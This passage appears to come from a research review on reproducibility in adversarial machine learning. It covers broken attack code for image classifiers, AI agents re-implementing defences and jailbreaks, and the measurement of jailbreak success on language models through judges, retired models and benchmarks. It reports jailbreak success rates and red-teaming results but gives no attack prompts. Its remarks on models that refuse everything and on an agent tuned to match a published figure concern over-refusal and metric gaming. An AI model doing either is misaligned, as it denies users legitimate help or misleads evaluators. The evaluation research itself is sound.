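ART's low score is partly due to the benchmark's limit on passes. More random starts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller changes. Without that limit, the extra starts might do little harm or even help.

The ImageNet results are more surprising because the library copy beat the original by almost 60 points. The loss function is probably the cause, though the benchmark reports no run changing only the loss. Original code is usually the safest choice for testing a defence, since the aim is to find out whether that particular defence works. The best implementation of an attack is the one that finds the most errors, even if it isn't the original.

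A new defence can therefore look more robust than an old one just because it faced a weaker version of APGD.

*AttackBench* found programs that crash, including one that fails if any image is still correctly classified after the attack's first step. Crashes are easy to notice, so an attack that runs normally but works badly is more dangerous. One warning sign is a success rate below 100% with no limit on the size of the change to the image. For example, the Foolbox library's version of an attack called BB reached only 38% to 43% on CIFAR-10. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that library developers often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and advise researchers to inspect an implementation before relying on it.

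### How much published code still runs

Carlini's advice to compare a copy with existing code assumes that the existing code works. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, had to get a large collection of published defences running in order to build a benchmark for AI agents. They began with nearly all the papers posted to the preprint server arXiv over ten years:

| Step | Papers left |
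|---|---|
| All papers collected | 612,495 |
| A simple text classifier selects papers on adversarial machine learning | Just over 10,000 |
| GPT-4o selects possible defences | 1,652 |
| The researchers select varied defences with public code | 211 |
| The code runs | 46 |

Only 22% of the 211 defences ran after a few hours of work on each. Most failures came from outdated libraries or from missing instructions for installing the software or training a new model. The researchers stress that a failure does not mean the paper is wrong, since they often couldn't recreate a suitable software environment. The 46 papers with working defences correspond to 40 code repositories and 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and some defences have a second version by other programmers.

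Carlini, Rando and colleagues left out most of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, and someone prepared to spend a week on each defence would have got more of them running, so the 22% is not a success rate for the whole field. It also doesn't measure how closely the re-implemented defences match the originals. The researchers warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified some defences, so a successful attack in the benchmark is not conclusive evidence against the original.

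Age probably matters a good deal. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues obtained code for all thirteen defences they studied, and those defences were recent.

### AI agents as copiers

Reproducing earlier models would take much less effort if AI agents could do it reliably. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent is given the paper and code for a defence and must produce images that fool it. The agent that did best on the 51 real implementations succeeded on 21% of them, and on 54% of 24 defences that programmers had rewritten as clear teaching exercises. Another agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 13% of the real implementations and 75% of the exercises. These rates are out of date, because agents have become much more capable since early 2025. The gap between the two sets still suggests that untidy research code caused much of the difficulty, since the exercises also implement defences from the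 literature.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) uses several agents to turn papers about attacks on language models into working code. One agent writes a plan from the paper, and another checks the finished program against it line by line. When the paper is ambiguous, the agents consult the original code for details such as default values and when to retry. *RECLAIM* (2026) examines whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers in general. No one seems to have published a measurement yet of how faithfully agents re-implement defences for image classifiers.

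Agents should help most with the failures that Carlini, Rando and colleagues met most often, such as outdated libraries. Replacing a library is tedious, but it is easy to check whether the program then runs and gives the right clean accuracy. Missing information is harder to fix, because no agent can recover the settings of the logit-pairing paper's attack suite if nobody wrote them down. An agent could try many settings until its result matched the published 30.2%, but several combinations might give that number, so a match would not show which one the paper used. With a defence like Sabre, an agent rewarded for matching the published figure might reproduce the bug.

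### What to report for a later copy

Most of these problems would have been easier to detect if the original papers had supplied a few more things:

- **Trained weights and sample outputs.** A later user can load the network and compare its logits on a few fixed images. In the draft of his critique, Carlini describes a thorough version of this check. After moving a DeepSec network from one software framework to another, he confirmed that both versions gave the same predictions, with the same confidence, on every training and test image.
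- **Code with exact library versions.** Any later change to the defence needs its own version number, so that readers know which version produced which result.
- **Every training setting, including defaults.** For adversarial training, this includes the training attack's starting point, number of steps and step size.
- **A full description of the test attack.** Readers need the library and its version, the loss function, the number of steps and the number of random starts.
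- **Results for each attack separately.** If the logit-pairing paper had given its accuracy under ten-step PGD alone, Xie and Yuille could have compared their 38.1% with it directly.
- **The number of runs and their spread.** Without these, a later researcher can't tell whether a difference of a few points is an error in the copy.

Researchers who re-implement a model should test it under the original conditions and report the result before they change the architecture, the settings or the attack. If the result differs from the published figure, they can report both and list the settings they had to guess.

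## Comparisons on language models that change or disappear

Researchers can test a copy under the original conditions only while those conditions still exist. Much language model research uses chat models that a company runs on its own servers, can change without notice and eventually shuts down. For these models, robustness usually means refusing harmful requests even when someone words them to get past the refusal. A prompt worded this way is called a jailbreak. Researchers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

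Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that robustness is harder to define and measure for language models than for image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier can change the image only within a fixed limit, and it succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. Prompts have no comparable limit, and a second language model, called the judge, usually decides whether an answer is harmful. A commercial chat service may also filter the model's inputs and outputs, so if a result changes after a year, outsiders often can't tell which part of the service changed.

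### How quickly models disappear

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, searched 74,029 papers on language processing to see which models each paper used. They found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, providers had shut down at least one of the closed models used in 34.3% of these papers, and all of the closed models used in 1,348 of them. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version. A name like "GPT-4" covers several versions, so a reader may not know which one to test even while all of them are available.

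The share is probably much higher now. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several other models for shutdown on 23 October 2026, according to *When the Model Retires* (2026), and GPT-4 alone appears in 6,513 of the papers. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counts 172 papers that cite Claude Sonnet 3.5, a third of which were published after Anthropic had already retired the model.

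Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are safer only for people who run the weights themselves. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, used eight open models through a commercial host, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Another model had never returned a usable answer. Sarkar later suspected that the study's own time limit was the cause, but by then the host had retired that model too.

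When a new paper changes both the model and the test conditions, researchers can separate the two effects only by running the old model under the new conditions, as in the first section. They can do this for an image classifier with some retraining, but nobody outside the company can do it for a closed model that has been shut down.

### What has to match besides the model

Even when the model is still available, two tests of it are comparable only if several other things agree:

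- the exact version, including the numerical precision of its weights
- the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model
- the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends
- the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each word
- the set of harmful requests
- the attacker's budget of attempts or computing time
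- the judge, including its own version and instructions

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, measured how much some of these matter. They ran one automated attack, GCG, on one open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 100 requests. Their reference setup used the template recommended by Meta, the model's developer, 16-bit weights, and a strict filter that rejects prompts no user could actually type. They then changed one thing at a time:

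| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference | 77% |
| Template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Filter from a widely used version of the attack | 78% |
| Filter that allows unusual characters | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A careful researcher might choose any of the first five setups, yet their results differ by up to 14 points. Some of that could be chance, since a rate near 77% on 100 requests has a standard error of about four points, although the noise in the differences may be smaller because every run used the same requests. The 30-point drop without a system message is far too large to be chance. A paper that left out the system message could report the same model as much more robust.

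Most public sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some studies use as few as 40. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of 42% to 58%.

Giving an attack more attempts can inflate its measured success rate, because there are more answers the judge could wrongly flag. Suppose a judge flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful. This adds at most one percentage point to the success rate of an attack that gets one attempt per request. An attack that gets 100 attempts, and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them, has a 63% chance of a false success on each request (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, if the errors are independent). The second attack would look far stronger even if neither ever produced a harmful answer.

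Attack success rates also need a counterpart to clean accuracy that measures how a model handles harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score against attacks. Beyer and colleagues want every defence tested on harmless requests too. Yet 20 of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys reviewed in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) evaluate attacks by success rate alone.

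### A result that did not reproduce

In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that a simple jailbreak worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, GPT-4 stopped refusing, but its answers were mostly too vague or incoherent to be useful.

Much of the disagreement about how well jailbreaks work comes from how success is defined. Many early studies counted any answer that was not an explicit refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues instead scored answers from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing they were, with 0 for a refusal. They compared nine automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. The judge that searched for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while their own two judges were within about 0.02 of the human average. On their set of 313 requests, most jailbreaks scored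 well below the success rates reported in the original papers.

They also found that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to make the answers worse. GPT-4o scored lower on a standard multiple-choice test of harmless questions when the questions were rewritten using these jailbreaks. So a judge that checks only for refusals will tend to overrate these jailbreaks.

Two other projects from 2024 tried to set common conditions. *HarmBench* ran 18 attack methods against 33 language models with the same requests and judge. *JailbreakBench* archived the actual jailbreak prompts to give later researchers "a stable basis of comparison", and ranked attacks and defences by the same metrics.

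### Judges go out of date too

A shared judge makes scores comparable only if it is equally accurate on every model. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench judge with one from StrongREJECT on 5.3 million answers from 25 models. The gap between the attack success rates measured with the two judges varied by up to 24 points from model to model, so changing the judge could change which model looked safer.

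Beyer and colleagues' clearest example compares OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By their reading of a published chart, an automated judge rated o1 safe on 87.5% of the StrongREJECT requests and Claude on 78.9%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.004). Human raters rated them safe on 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had made more mistakes on Claude's answers. The study that published the chart also included larger internal tests, and Beyer and colleagues accept its overall findings.

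*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges did little better than chance at matching human labels. The human raters saw only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded the obvious refusals, so the judges' accuracy on all answers would be higher. But the flagged answers are the ones counted as successes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

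### Re-running published attacks in 2026

*Jailbreak Foundry*, the largest recent set of re-runs, used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks in one code base, 22 of them with the help of the original code. Each attack then ran on a model from its own paper, with the original judge where that was practical. On average, the new success rates were 0.26 points above the published ones. Individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 too high, with a typical error of 5.7 points. The agents got a second try when a result was more than 10 points too low, but not when it was too high. Without the second tries, the average would have been one or two points below the published rates.

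The work first appeared in February 2026. Nine of its 30 re-runs used GPT-4 and one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models have been retired, so outsiders can't repeat a third of the re-runs.

The project also ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 29.5% on GPT-5.1, the newest of the ten. The ranking of the attacks also changed, which matters more for choosing a baseline. Attacks that revise their prompts in response to the model's answers averaged 71.5% on GPT-4, against 45.0% for attacks that try many variants. On GPT-5.1 the figures were 26.8% and 50.9%. A researcher who compared the two kinds only on GPT-4 would have chosen the weaker kind for GPT-5.1.

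The October 2026 benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons uses only open models, partly because the terms of closed services may forbid such tests (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). It puts 264 harmful requests to each model, first plainly and then as jailbreaks. Across eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates reported in the papers that introduced the attacks. They suggest that definitions of success differ and that newer models may resist older attacks better.

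Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand the altered requests, or given disguised answers that the judge missed. A low success rate for old attacks on a new model is therefore only weak evidence that the model is robust.

Readers also can't use the judge's published error rates to correct the results. On answers that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it had flagged safe answers that often throughout the benchmark, every model would have scored at least 37.9% unsafe. The overall unsafe rate under attack was half that, so the judge must have behaved differently on the benchmark's answers.

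The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark and 7.57 in the new one. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this drop as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions. Running some of the earlier models through the new version would have shown how much of the drop came from changes to the benchmark.

### Old open models or current systems

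Some researchers prefer to keep old open models as fixed reference points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used four open models that were no longer the newest and excluded closed ones because providers update or withdraw them without notice. It argues that the judges' failures should still carry over to later models. Its own results give some reason to doubt this, since on responses to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench judge classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers correctly and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

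The opposing view is that people need to know about the systems now in use, even if the results soon go out of date. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues worry about results going out of date, but still call using the newest models legitimate and often necessary, since a newly released system may be what a study is about. An open model also can't fully substitute for a commercial service, because the downloaded weights come without the company's filters.

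Rando and colleagues think both kinds of work are worthwhile, as long as a paper says whether it studies real-world security or tries to advance scientific understanding. This distinction fits the three questions from the first section. An answer about whether a particular service is vulnerable today needs a date and a version. Comparing two attacks requires models that other people can still run in five years, and the reversal between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 suggests that it requires several.

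Researchers also don't always have to choose between an open model and a recent one. The MLCommons panel includes two open models released in 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. A study of a closed system could run the same test on one current open model and one older one. This would require two extra sets of runs, but later studies could use the open models to compare their results with the original study's after the closed system is gone.

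Researchers can also save every prompt and answer. The MLCommons team restricts these records to authorised reviewers because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train on the test. Researchers can apply a better judge to the saved answers years later, which would settle a dispute like the one over the 43%, but they can't use them to find out how the old model would have responded to a new attack.
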